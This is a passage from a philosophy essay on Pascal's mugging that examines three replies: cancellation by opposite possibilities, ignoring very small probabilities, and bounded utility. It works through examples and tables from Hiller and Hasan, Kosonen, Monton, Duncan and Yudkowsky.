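A victim can protect herself by rejecting self-indication, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. If she accepted it, with these numbers she would have to think the big world 10,000 times more likely than the small one before she met a mugger, just because it contains more people. Self-sampling has a similar problem in the other direction, because it counts against any theory on which people like her are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, including a theory that humanity has a long and populous future. A physicist who accepts self-sampling has some reason to reject a colleague's equations for dark energy, however well they fit the data.

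## The reply that opposite possibilities cancel out

The leverage penalty and the complexity prior protect the victim by lowering her credence in the mugger's promise. In the many-muggers reply, which adapts an old objection to Pascal's wager, she keeps that credence but also considers what might happen if she refuses. Some other being might reward her just as richly for keeping her money. If she thinks this is as likely as the mugger's reward, the two possible rewards cancel, and the only remaining difference between paying and refusing is the money in her wallet.

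### From rival gods to rival muggers

Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam could reason in the same way. Duncan (2018) develops this objection in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Suppose there might be a god who saves only Christians or a god who saves only Muslims. Both faiths then have infinite expected utility, so the wager no longer favours Christianity, but an atheist still does worse than either believer. If there might also be a god who saves everyone, atheism has infinite expected utility too, though more of the possible gods would save a believer. To remove that advantage, the atheist needs a possible god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. Any credence in this god above zero is enough, as it is for Pascal's God.

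Hiller and Hasan cite James Cargile's *Pascal's Wager* (1966) as a forerunner of their reply. The rival source of reward does not have to be a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest a machine that gives infinite pleasure to people whatever they believe. The notes also mention the philosopher Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

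Duncan thinks the objection fails in this simple form. He imagines someone drawing a ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if the ball is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet the first is obviously better. Any repair to the theory that makes probabilities matter for the tickets will make them matter for the gods too. Duncan's repair is to replace infinity with a finite number so large that nothing in this life comes close to it. Chen and Rubio, who keep the infinite reward but measure it in surreal numbers, also conclude that the right bet depends on how likely a person thinks each god is.

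The mugger's prize is finite from the start, so the same holds for him. Let p be the victim's credence that she will receive N utils if she pays, and q her credence that she will receive N utils if she refuses. If paying costs her 1 util, then:

expected gain from paying = (p − q) × N − 1

Bostrom's Pascal has a p of 10^-16 and an offer of 10^18 days, so he should refuse only if q is more than 99% of p. He therefore needs an argument that the two credences are very nearly equal, not just that q is above zero.

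### Pascal's function and the mugger's boss

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal first tries to escape by choosing his probabilities carefully. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to deliver x days of bliss if he promises x days. Pascal answers with a function:

credence in a promise of x days = 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

This gives a promise of a single day about a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept, and larger promises a smaller chance. Multiplying the credence by x shows that no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day.

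To value the offer before he hears the number, Pascal also has to guess which number the mugger will name. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2^x, so one day has a probability of 1/2, two days 1/4, and so on. His expected gain from handing over the wallet is then:

1/2 × 1/(10^6 × 1,001) + 1/4 × 2/(10^6 × 1,002) + 1/8 × 3/(10^6 × 1,003) + … ≈ 2 × 10^-9 days

(The paper gives about 1 × 10^-9, but the error does not affect the argument.) That is less than a fifth of a millisecond of bliss, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

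The mugger's boss now steps into the alley. Whenever the mugger would promise x days, 2^x others like him will silently promise Pascal x days as well. This multiplies each term of the sum by 2^x, which removes the 1/2^x that kept the terms small:

1/(10^6 × 1,001) + 2/(10^6 × 1,002) + 3/(10^6 × 1,003) + …

The terms now rise towards one millionth, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal objects that the story is crazy and gives it a credence of 10^-18. This credence divides the sum by 10^18, which only makes it grow more slowly. The sum still exceeds one day after about 10^24 terms and eventually exceeds any number of days.

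Pascal gives in too easily. Together, the boss's people are offering x × 2^x days. If he had treated this as one large promise and applied his function to the total, the promise would again have been worth less than a millionth of a day, and the sum would have stayed small. The boss wins only because Pascal gives each of her people the credence he would give one man promising x days. He complains that her story is the earlier trick in disguise, and he switches to a function with 2^x in the denominator, which makes the sum converge. The mugger then asks what reason he has for the new function besides wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal admits that he has none.

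He sums up his position as a four-way dilemma:

1. If his credence never falls below some fixed level above zero, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it.
2. If his credence falls only as fast as the promises grow, the boss can produce a sum like that of the St Petersburg game, which never settles.
3. If his credence falls much faster than the promises grow, he is safe for now, but he has to change the function whenever the mugger or the boss adds to the story, and his only reason for each change is that it gives the answer he wants.
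4. If he refuses to give any probabilities, he has no special reason to refuse in this case, and he may have to refuse everywhere else.

The complaint about changing the function is fair against Pascal, but someone who accepts Hanson's point that few people can hold the fate of many has a reason besides wanting to refuse for lowering their credence as the number of people at stake grows. Hiller and Hasan look for a solution that does not require a particular function.

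### What the mugger left out

A stranger who has been listening asks how anyone knows that the other people in the alley are working with the mugger. Suppose Pascal declines, the mugger walks away, and one of these people gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal reminds him that they agreed not to give a probability of zero to anything possible. The stranger then asks for a list of every reward Pascal might receive for refusing, with a probability for each, and the mugger protests that there are too many to think of.

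According to the stranger, the mugger got Pascal to include one remote possibility in his calculation, but Pascal left out the opposite possibilities. Expected utility theory requires a person to consider what might happen on every option, but Pascal had worked out the value of paying in detail and had hardly considered the value of refusing.

Pascal first proposes that every story that breaks the laws of nature has the same minimal probability. The mugger points out that this can't be right, because some of these stories are combinations of others. A wizard who grants bliss and also turns the moon green must be less likely than a wizard who grants bliss. The stranger agrees and offers the weaker claim that for each far-fetched result of paying, there is an equally probable and equally valuable far-fetched result of refusing. Pascal can therefore ignore both.

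His example is a wallet that grows wings. The wallet is more likely to fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over than if he keeps it, so that event does not have the same probability on both options. But if Pascal keeps the wallet, it might fly into his own sink, and as far as anyone can tell that is just as likely as it flying into the mugger's sink if he hands it over. The mugger replies that Pascal's sink is probably bigger. This joke is also a serious objection, since a bigger sink is easier to land in.

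### Why this is not a rule against small probabilities

Hiller and Hasan reject the idea that a person may ignore a possibility just because it is unlikely, and they use two examples to show how their reply differs. In the first, Pascal drives his car. The greenhouse gases he emits have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. These chances don't fully cancel, so he should count the difference against making the journey, however small it is.

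In the second, the mugger might be about to knock Pascal out and take the wallet. He might do it in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or ten seconds plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities is extremely unlikely, perhaps less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. Someone who ignored every possibility below a certain probability could divide the danger finely enough to ignore all of it. Pascal instead takes several steps back, and the stranger explains that he is right to, because moving away makes a blow less likely at each of those instants. Staying put offers no matching protection, so the possibilities don't cancel out.

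The reply therefore sets no threshold and treats small probabilities like any others. It also applies to cases without a mugger, such as the St Petersburg game, which Pascal reconsiders at the end of the dialogue. The chance of fifty heads in a row is about one in 10^15. If he saw that happen, he would sooner suspect that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation than celebrate his winnings. He begins to wonder whether, past a certain point, he is just as likely to receive an enormous prize however the coins fall.

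### How exact the match must be

Yudkowsky considered cancellation when he first posed the problem in a 2007 post, and he accepted it as an answer to Pascal's wager. Every god has a rival, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and because all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. But finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match, and larger payoffs require a closer match. For a payoff of a googolplex lives, the two probabilities must agree to about a googol decimal places before the price of the wallet can determine the choice.

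Several readers of the post still defended cancellation. One noted that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, cause vast suffering outside our simulation, but that people type them anyway because nothing makes that result more likely than its opposite. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that calculated the probabilities, without wanting them to be equal, could rely on their coming out exactly equal. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a difference of two to the power of minus a googolplex would outweigh every ordinary concern. He returns to the idea in *Pascal's Muggle*, where the physicist who found the dark-energy equations wonders whether everything she does might be "exactly balanced, down to the googolth decimal point or so" in its effect on the far future, and her colleague asks how that could possibly work.

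Under a complexity prior, "he saves them if she pays" and "he saves them if she refuses" have exactly the same prior if their shortest programs are the same length. But if the second program is one bit longer, its prior is half as large, and it cancels only half of the mugger's expected payoff. For the payoffs to cancel completely, the lengths would have to match for every such pair, and everything the victim has observed would have to support both hypotheses equally.

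Another reader suggested that the victim may have the sign wrong, so that refusing saves the 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky answered that a negative difference causes the same problem. An agent that favoured refusing by such a margin would keep its five dollars, but it would also sacrifice the whole Earth to avoid paying them. A similar problem arises in the comments under *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, a later post on LessWrong. One reader argues that if it is possible to create vast numbers of happy minds at all, there are probably better ways to spend money on it than giving it to muggers. That may well be true, but the victim would then have to pursue a different long shot, when she had hoped to return to her ordinary concerns.

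Opposite possibilities that match exactly can also fail to cancel if there are infinitely many of them. As with the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, the total then depends on how the victim pairs them. Hiller and Hasan could reply that she should pair each outcome with the one that differs from it only in whether she paid. This rule is sensible, but expected utility theory doesn't contain it, so their claim to leave the classical theory unchanged is too strong.

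### Whether having no reason to prefer either side makes them equal

Hiller and Hasan's stranger argues that Pascal, given his evidence, has no reason to assign one set of possibilities a greater total value than the other. The stranger concedes that some of the possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense", and Hiller and Hasan do not claim to have measured anything to a googol decimal places.

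A bent coin shows how symmetrical evidence could be enough for opposite possibilities to cancel exactly. Suppose a woman knows that a coin is bent and favours one side, but not which side. She knows the chance of heads is not one half, yet her credence in heads should surely be exactly one half, because her evidence for heads is the same as her evidence for tails. She doesn't need to measure the coin to reach that figure. If Pascal's evidence about paying and refusing is symmetrical in the same way, he doesn't need precise measurements either, and Yudkowsky's demand for precision does not defeat the reply.

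Some philosophers deny even this much. Weatherson's complaint about splitting credence evenly between oneself and a duplicate, that it treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of the chances, applies to the coin as well. But a person can accept an even split for the coin and still doubt that Pascal is in the same position. She has no evidence about which way the coin is bent. Pascal has a good deal of evidence about the man in front of him, and some of it may favour paying while some favours refusing. (Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's own speech counts against him.)

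Duncan compares a god who saves Christians with a god who saves sceptics. He thinks scripture slightly favours the first, since no scripture supports the second. Morality favours the second, since it is less unjust to reward people for respecting a lack of evidence than for ignoring it. Both gods are extremely unlikely, and Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations finely enough to say which is more probable. He concludes that the comparison is indeterminate, not that the two are equally probable, and that the wager therefore gives no verdict.

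The two conclusions have different implications for a small bribe. Suppose the mugger offers Pascal a penny to hand over an empty wallet, with the same promise of bliss. If the remote possibilities cancel exactly, only the penny is left to consider, and Pascal should take it. If he can't tell which side is larger, the penny doesn't settle whether he should accept, because the unknown difference might be worth quadrillions of days. For the same reason, the ten livres in his real wallet don't settle whether he should refuse the original offer. Being unable to tell is therefore enough to defeat the mugger's claim that Pascal must pay, but Pascal has a positive reason to refuse only if the possibilities cancel exactly.

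The many-muggers reply is therefore strongest when nobody has made an offer. A person typing QWERTYUIOP, or wondering whether to give her wallet to a silent stranger in a stadium, is much like the woman with the bent coin. Once a mugger has made an offer, the opposite possibilities no longer look alike, and the victim needs a further argument that the offer changes nothing or makes paying less attractive.

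The same distinction divides the cases that Balfour's mugger raises in the pub. Hiller and Hasan say that their reply answers him only where the tiny risks to future people are symmetrical, which they believe is true of at least some of them. Driving to either shop might cause the collision with the diplomat, and the younger Pascal has no reason to think one route more likely to cause it than the other. The possible benefit of buying the pint is harder to cancel, because if the brewery really is making a vaccine, another £2 towards its electricity is more likely to help than to hinder. He therefore needs some other reason not to buy it.

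## Ignoring very small probabilities

The younger Pascal might refuse to buy the pint because the chance that it helps is too small. On his own figures, the probability that it secures humanity's long future is only 10^-17, and most people ignore risks a billion times larger. Small-probability discounting makes this habit a rule. A person making a decision treats every probability below some threshold as zero, however much is at stake. Unlike a leverage penalty, the rule does not change her beliefs, so she can still think the mugger might be honest while giving that possibility no weight in her choice.

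### From Bernoulli to Monton

The rule of ignoring very small probabilities is almost as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in a letter of September 1713, which appears in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. The player threw a die until it showed a six, and the prize could double with every throw. Bernoulli's solution was that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected", even when they add a great deal to the expected prize.

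Nicholas Smith revived the idea in 2014. Hájek and Jackson quote his principle that for any lottery there is some probability above zero such that a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that. Under this principle, the victim may ignore the mugger but doesn't have to. In the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) notes that Smith lets the threshold vary with the situation and allows that it might not apply to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. A mugger who makes one definite offer could claim that exemption.

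Bradley Monton goes further. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that we should ignore very small probabilities, because people who maximise expected utility can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". In its simplest form, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the rule has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities.
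2. Remove every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Divide each remaining probability by the total of those that remain, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility on the new probabilities.

In Bostrom's example, paying gives Pascal a 10^-16 chance of a quintillion happy days, and otherwise he loses his wallet. If he ignores that chance because it is so small, he treats the loss as certain, so paying is worth −1 util and refusing is worth 0. The mugger cannot change this by promising more. Ignoring small probabilities also means the victim never has to add up infinitely many outcomes, since at most 10,000 outcomes can meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

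Kosonen uses a story to show why someone might want such a rule. Satan offers Pascal the toss of a biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan returns with the same offer. He can return about 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the probability that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. If it does land heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal maximises expected utility, so he accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. The story challenges the common defence that maximising expected utility works out best in the long run, since Pascal's policy is almost certain to be a disaster even over a billion years.

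### Where to put the threshold

Buffon and Condorcet, two other early supporters of the rule, took their thresholds from the risks of death that sensible people disregard. Monton took his from a run of coin tosses. The table applies each threshold to the coin version of the St Petersburg game, in which every outcome that is not ignored adds half a ruble to the expected prize.

| Author | Threshold | Basis | Value of the St Petersburg game | Bostrom's 10^-16 is smaller by a factor of |
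|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | 6.5 rubles | 1 trillion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | 8.5 rubles | about 69 billion |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | About 50 tails in a row | about 25 rubles | about 5 |

All three thresholds let Pascal refuse the mugger, but the two older ones are too high for everyday decisions. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them, and few would call this a mistake.

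Monton's threshold avoids that problem but only just stops the mugger. Pascal's credence that the mugger has magical powers is 10^-15, which is above the threshold. If the mugger persuaded him that Operators of the Seventh Dimension never lie, Pascal's credence in the promise would also rise to 10^-15. Under Monton's rule, he would then have to count the offer in full, at 1,000 utils.

A sharp threshold makes such small changes decisive. At a credence of 4.9 × 10^-16, no promise is worth a penny to Pascal. At 5.1 × 10^-16, a promise of a quintillion days is worth 510 utils, and a larger promise could make it rational to give up everything he owns. Similarly, in the devil's chain of trades, a woman with Monton's threshold would accept about 35,200 trades, by which point she would be almost certain to die that night, and then refuse the next. Monton replies that there is no single correct threshold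 and that each person may set her own, within reason. The threshold could also be vague, with no exact point at which probabilities start to count. That would make the change less abrupt, but a person could still have to accept an absurd gamble if its probability were clearly above the vague region.

The LessWrong post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (MattAlexander 2025) asks whether anyone has a principled threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. It reports one of about 1 in a billion, which Christian Tarsney derives from our uncertainty about how much value exists regardless of what we do. The post finds a difficulty with every candidate it considers. One difficulty applies to any threshold, since a risk can be divided into pieces small enough to fall below it.

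### How finely to divide the possibilities

Pruss (2022) describes a game in which every outcome is too unlikely to count. A machine picks a whole number at random, from −1 up to some large limit, and pays the player that many dollars. If the limit is 19,998, there are 20,000 possible results, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The player can lose at most a dollar and wins nearly $10,000 on average, so she should obviously play. But if she uses Buffon's threshold, she has to ignore every outcome and has nothing left to evaluate.

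The problem also arises outside strange games. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's article on Pascal's mugging, a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone whose threshold lies between those figures will take the danger seriously if she thinks in centuries but ignore it if she thinks in minutes.

Kosonen considers fixing the level of detail in a natural way, by counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Pascal can then ignore differences in the weather when he lists the ways of losing his wallet. This doesn't help with Pruss's game, because the player prefers each prize to the one below it. She could lower her threshold until some outcomes are above it, but this fails if a dart is equally likely to land on any point of a board and each point has its own prize, because every point has a probability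 of zero.

The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. In Pruss's game, the player could treat prizes from $9,000 to $9,999 as one outcome. But grouping can also make the mugger's offer count again. Suppose Pascal groups the quintillion days with other very improbable windfalls until the group's probability reaches 1 in 2 quadrillion. If he values the group by averaging over its members, the mugger's share of its expected utility is still 10^-16 × 10^18, or 100 utils. To prevent this, he needs a rule about which outcomes to group, and the rule must not simply assume that the mugger's offer should be excluded.

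### Better tickets that rank lower

Naive discounting also leads to bad choices in simple cases. It implies that a person should be indifferent between a free lottery ticket and nothing if the ticket's chance of winning a million dollars is below the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that the person would be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same low probability.

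Letting the ignored outcomes break ties would give her a reason to take the free ticket, but Kosonen shows that this is not enough. The next example uses a threshold of 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Plain ticket | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Improved ticket | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

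The improved ticket is never worse than the plain one, and in state 2 it pays $90 more. But neither ticket has a large enough chance of paying $100, so the agent drops that outcome from both and rescales what is left:

plain ticket: 0.50/0.99 × $10 ≈ $5.05

improved ticket: 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5.00

The rule ranks the plain ticket higher because improving state 2 moved that state from an outcome that counts to one the rule ignores.

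A defender could ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. With states 2 and 3 removed, the tickets tie, and the tie-breaker favours the improved one. But her preferences can form a cycle if she compares options two at a time and merges states in which each option pays the same. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and she ignores states with a probability below 0.02. Ticket A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, ticket B always pays $10, and ticket C pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1. She prefers A to B because A's 0.02 chance of $1,000 meets the threshold. She prefers B to C because C's 0.01 chance of $1,000 does not. But when she compares C with A, 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays different amounts on them, and each is too unlikely to count. On the other 98 numbers, C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so she prefers C to A.

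### Small risks that add up

Risks that are each small enough to ignore may be too large to ignore together. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. In a crowd of 50,000, each person has at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit, which is below Buffon's threshold. If they ignore that chance, each of them should welcome the shot for her own sake, even though the bullet will very probably hit somebody.

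In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), a reply to Smith, Yoaav Isaacs argues that anyone who neglects small probabilities can end up accepting an enormous risk for very little reward by taking a small risk repeatedly. Suppose a button pays a penny each time a woman presses it, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing her. With Buffon's threshold, she ignores the danger and presses. The same reasoning applies to every later press. After 100,000 presses she would have earned $1,000, but her chance of still being alive would be less than 1%. Under the same rule, she would have refused all the presses if someone had offered them as a single gamble. A lower threshold does not solve the problem, because the button could carry a lower risk and she could press it more times.

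Smith and Monton answer that she should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. She should ask whether to adopt a plan of pressing the button 100,000 times, and that plan's probability of harm is far above her threshold. Sensible people think about seat belts this way, since a seat belt is unlikely to matter on any one journey.

But considering whole plans makes Pascal easier to mug. Suppose he expects to meet six muggers like Bostrom's, and whether one is honest doesn't affect the chance that the others are. The chance that at least one will deliver is about 6 × 10^-16, which is above Monton's threshold. The plan of paying all six therefore has an expected gain of 594 utils, so he should adopt it, although he would have refused any one of them alone.

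Under Kaj Sotala's proposal, which MattAlexander discusses, a person may ignore a kind of event if she expects it to happen less than once in her lifetime. Pascal could then meet a different mugger every night for fifty years and ignore them all, since he would expect only about 2 × 10^-12 of them to be honest. But the rule is too permissive about disasters. If the woman plans to press the button 10,000 times, the expected number of deaths is only 0.5, so she may ignore a 39% chance of dying.

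A lifetime rule also doesn't help when the similar choices belong to different people. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems, each with its own operator, have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores the small chance that her system will work, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators can avoid this by considering what they could achieve together. But then whether one of them should fire depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and she cannot affect what they do.

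### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas examine a version of the rule that avoids several of these problems, which Kosonen calls tail discounting. The agent orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. She then rescales the remaining probabilities and maximises expected utility, using the full expected utilities to break ties.

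It no longer matters how many pieces she divides the possibilities into. In Pruss's game, Buffon's threshold removes the two lowest and two highest prizes, and the average prize stays at $9,998.50. The tickets in the table now tie at about $5.11, and the tie-breaker correctly favours the improved one. Pascal still refuses the mugger, because the quintillion days fall entirely within the top slice that he ignores.

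The mugger's days may not stay in the ignored slice if Pascal already has some hope of something better. Suppose he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a heaven that lasts longer than a quintillion days. The ignored slice then comes out of his chance of heaven, and the mugger's days are counted. With a credence of 10^-16, they are again worth 100 utils. Pascal can avoid this by ranking the possible gains and losses from paying, compared with refusing, instead of ranking how well his whole existence might go.

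Kosonen's main objection is that someone who cuts off the tails will pay to lose an option. Suppose a man with a threshold of 0.01 holds a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 0.98. With the remaining probability of 0.02, a fair coin toss determines whether he wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. His overall chance of the loss is 0.01, so he cuts it off and values the gamble at $1.

A dealer now says that if the 2% case comes up, she will let him cancel the coin toss and leave with nothing. He knows he would accept, because the chance of losing a million would then be one half. But accepting would leave him with a 0.98 chance of $1 and a 0.02 chance of nothing, which he values today at only about 99 cents. He therefore pays her a fraction of a cent to withdraw the offer. He could have kept his original gamble for free by turning her down later, so he has paid only to stop himself from cancelling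 the toss. He might avoid the fee by resolving to stick to his plan, but he would then have to go through with the toss if the 2% case came up.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold change with the context does not avoid the dilemma.

### Ignoring claims for other reasons

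The size of a probability may be the wrong test for whether to ignore it. Hájek and Jackson report an example from Kaczmarek in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, even though snow there is extremely unlikely. Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel and Monton, therefore argue that we may ignore possibilities that are outlandish, as the Seventh Dimension is and snow in Los Angeles is not. Hájek and Jackson warn that most attempts to draw this line precisely create paradoxes of their own.

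Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence usually cannot settle the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that in such cases we sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero. This distinguishes Monton's coin from Bostrom's mugger, because anyone can calculate the chance of fifty tails in a row, whereas Pascal guessed his figure of 10^-16 and could as easily have said 10^-14 or 10^-30.

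Another proposal is to ignore possibilities one knows to be false before calculating. Pascal would then refuse because he knows that the mugger will not deliver. Kosonen objects that this requires knowing that merely very improbable things will not happen, such as a particular lottery ticket winning. She also objects that it leads to the same kind of exploitation as tail discounting.

### A mugger with evidence

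Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, and the victim's credence that he will save a quintillion lives rises to 1 in 1,000. That is above every threshold in the table, so she can't ignore the possibility. Under tail discounting, she should also pay, because the probability is now larger than the tail she ignores, and considering a whole plan of such payments only makes success more likely. Her threshold may still let her ignore promises to save larger numbers of lives, since the hole in the sky is little evidence that he can do so, but he can then name a number she finds more credible.

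A rule against considering outlandish possibilities could stop the mugger, but only if his story still counts as outlandish after his target has seen the sky open. She would then refuse to spend five dollars even though she believed it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a quintillion people. If the evidence makes the story too plausible for the rule to exclude, she has to pay. The same is true if she had relied on knowing that he was lying, or on having too little evidence to set a probability.

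One commenter on MattAlexander's post proposes limiting the payment instead of ignoring the probability. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over repeated bets, a bettor never stakes a larger share of her wealth than the probability of winning. With a credence of 1 in 1,000, the victim would pay at most a thousandth of what she owns, whatever the mugger promised. However, the formula relies on reinvesting winnings, and she can't reinvest lives saved in another world. It also works badly against threats. Another commenter imagines a mugger who demands 90% of her wealth and says that if she refuses, he will take all but a googolplexth of it. Because the formula measures wealth by its logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, she would have to pay even if she thought there was only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he meant it.

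## Limits on how much an outcome can be worth

Bounded utility has both a lower and an upper limit, unlike the logarithm in the Kelly formula. Kosonen calls utility bounded if, for some number M, every outcome is worth more than −M and less than M. A prize with probability p can add at most p × M to the expected utility of paying, whatever the mugger promises. This limit holds without the victim having to lower her credence, ignore small probabilities or find an opposite possibility that cancels his offer.

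A limit also gives every option a finite expected utility. If all utilities lie between −M and M, their probability-weighted average does too, however many hypotheses the victim considers, so the infinite sums in de Blanc's theorem converge. This is the strongest point in favour of bounded utility, because it requires no assumption about how fast her credences fall as the promises grow.

### One offer under two limits

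Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of

B × n / (n + B)

where B is the limit. While n is small compared with B, saving n lives is worth almost exactly n. Saving B lives is worth half the limit. Beyond that each further life adds less and less, and the total never reaches B. The table gives the expected value of the mugger's offer, in lives, to a victim whose credence in it is 10^-16 whatever number he names.

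| Lives promised | Expected value if B = 10^12 | Expected value if B = 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| 10^12 | 5 × 10^-5 | 10^-4 |
| 10^18 | about 10^-4 | about 99 |
| 10^20 | about 10^-4 | 5,000 |
| A googolplex | just under 10^-4 | just under 10^4 |

Whether she should pay depends on what else her five dollars could do. In Wilkinson's malaria example, $2,000 prevents one death, so five dollars saves 1/400 of a life on average. Under the lower limit, the mugger's offer is worth at most 1/25 of that, so she should refuse. Under the higher limit, a promise of a googolplex lives is worth almost 10,000 lives to her, so she should be willing to pay him nearly $20 million.

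It therefore isn't enough for her to say that value must stop growing somewhere, because a limit protects her only if it is low compared with 1 divided by her credence, which is 10^16 here. A limit of 10^20 would be low enough if her credence were 10^-30, but even a much lower limit of 10^12 would be too high if her credence were 10^-6.

Kosonen points out that a person with bounded utility would still pay some amount for any payoff the mugger offers. On these figures, that amount is about 20 cents with the lower limit. She won't lose all her money to one offer, but Kosonen adds that she might if the mugger kept repeating it.

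Unlike a probability threshold, a limit lets her respond gradually to evidence. If the mugger tears open the sky and her credence rises to 1 in 1,000, his offer is worth up to a billion lives even under the lower limit, and she should pay, which seems reasonable given what she has seen.

### Where to put the limit

LessWrong discussions of bounded utility include *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* and the more recent *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (October 2025), which defends bounded utility. A reader of the later post objected that a limit small enough to matter in practice looks like scope insensitivity, the failure to care more when more people are at stake, while a limit as large as the mugger's numbers makes no practical difference. The reply was that the limit is somewhat, but not wildly, above the value of the best future humanity could hope for.

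A limit of 10^12 does not make anyone insensitive to the numbers in ordinary choices. Saving 10,000 lives is still worth ten times as much as saving 1,000, to within about one part in 100 million. (This assumes that she counts only the lives at stake, and not all the value the world already contains.)

A low limit undervalues humanity's future, which Balfour's mugger put at ten quadrillion (10^16) lives. If a disaster cut that to 10^15, nine quadrillion people would never live, but under a limit of 10^12 the loss would count as only about 900 million lives, or about one ten-millionth of a life for each missing person. Raising the limit to 10^20 would restore nearly all of their value, but it would also make the mugger's offer worth accepting again. A victim with a credence of 10^-16 can't fully value a future that large and also turn down every offer the mugger could make.

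She may also be unsure where her limit lies. Suppose she is almost certain it is 10^12, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is 10^20. If she averages over the two possibilities, her effective limit is about 10^17, and the mugger's offer can be worth up to ten lives. The average is still bounded, but it protects her only if she gives very little credence to high limits.

### Reasons for a limit that do not mention the mugger

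A limit would be easier to accept if there were a reason for it besides avoiding the mugging. Kosonen argues for a limit from Continuity, an axiom that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility theory. Suppose X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. Continuity implies that a gamble between X and Z is worse than Y when the chance of Z is high enough, though still below 1.

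If utility has no upper limit, there can be an endless series of prizes, each at least twice as good as the one before. A St Petersburg game with these prizes has infinite expected utility, and so does any chance of playing it, however small. This violates Continuity, which requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble with a small enough chance of X, and otherwise Z, is worse than Y. If X is the St Petersburg game and Y and Z have finite utility, every such gamble is better than Y.

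The argument applies only if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem does not cover them, so a person can accept it and still have an unbounded utility function. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms cover these gambles and imply that utility is bounded.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on a different result, the philosopher Vann McGee's proof that a series of bets, each of which looks favourable, can guarantee a loss for someone with unbounded utility. In the following version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Each bet is cancelled unless the first heads comes on one of the two tosses listed for it.

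| Bet | Loses | Gains | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 util if the first heads is on toss 1 | 6 utils if it is on toss 2 | 1 util |
| 2 | 7 utils if it is on toss 2 | 22 utils if it is on toss 3 | 1 util |
| 3 | 23 utils if it is on toss 3 | 62 utils if it is on toss 4 | 1 util |

The series continues forever, and she accepts every bet because each has positive expected utility. If the first heads comes on toss 2, she wins 6 utils and loses 7, and if it comes on toss 3, she wins 22 and loses 23. Whenever it comes, she ends up 1 util worse off. Nobody can exploit a person with bounded utility this way, because the stakes soon exceed anything she could win or lose.

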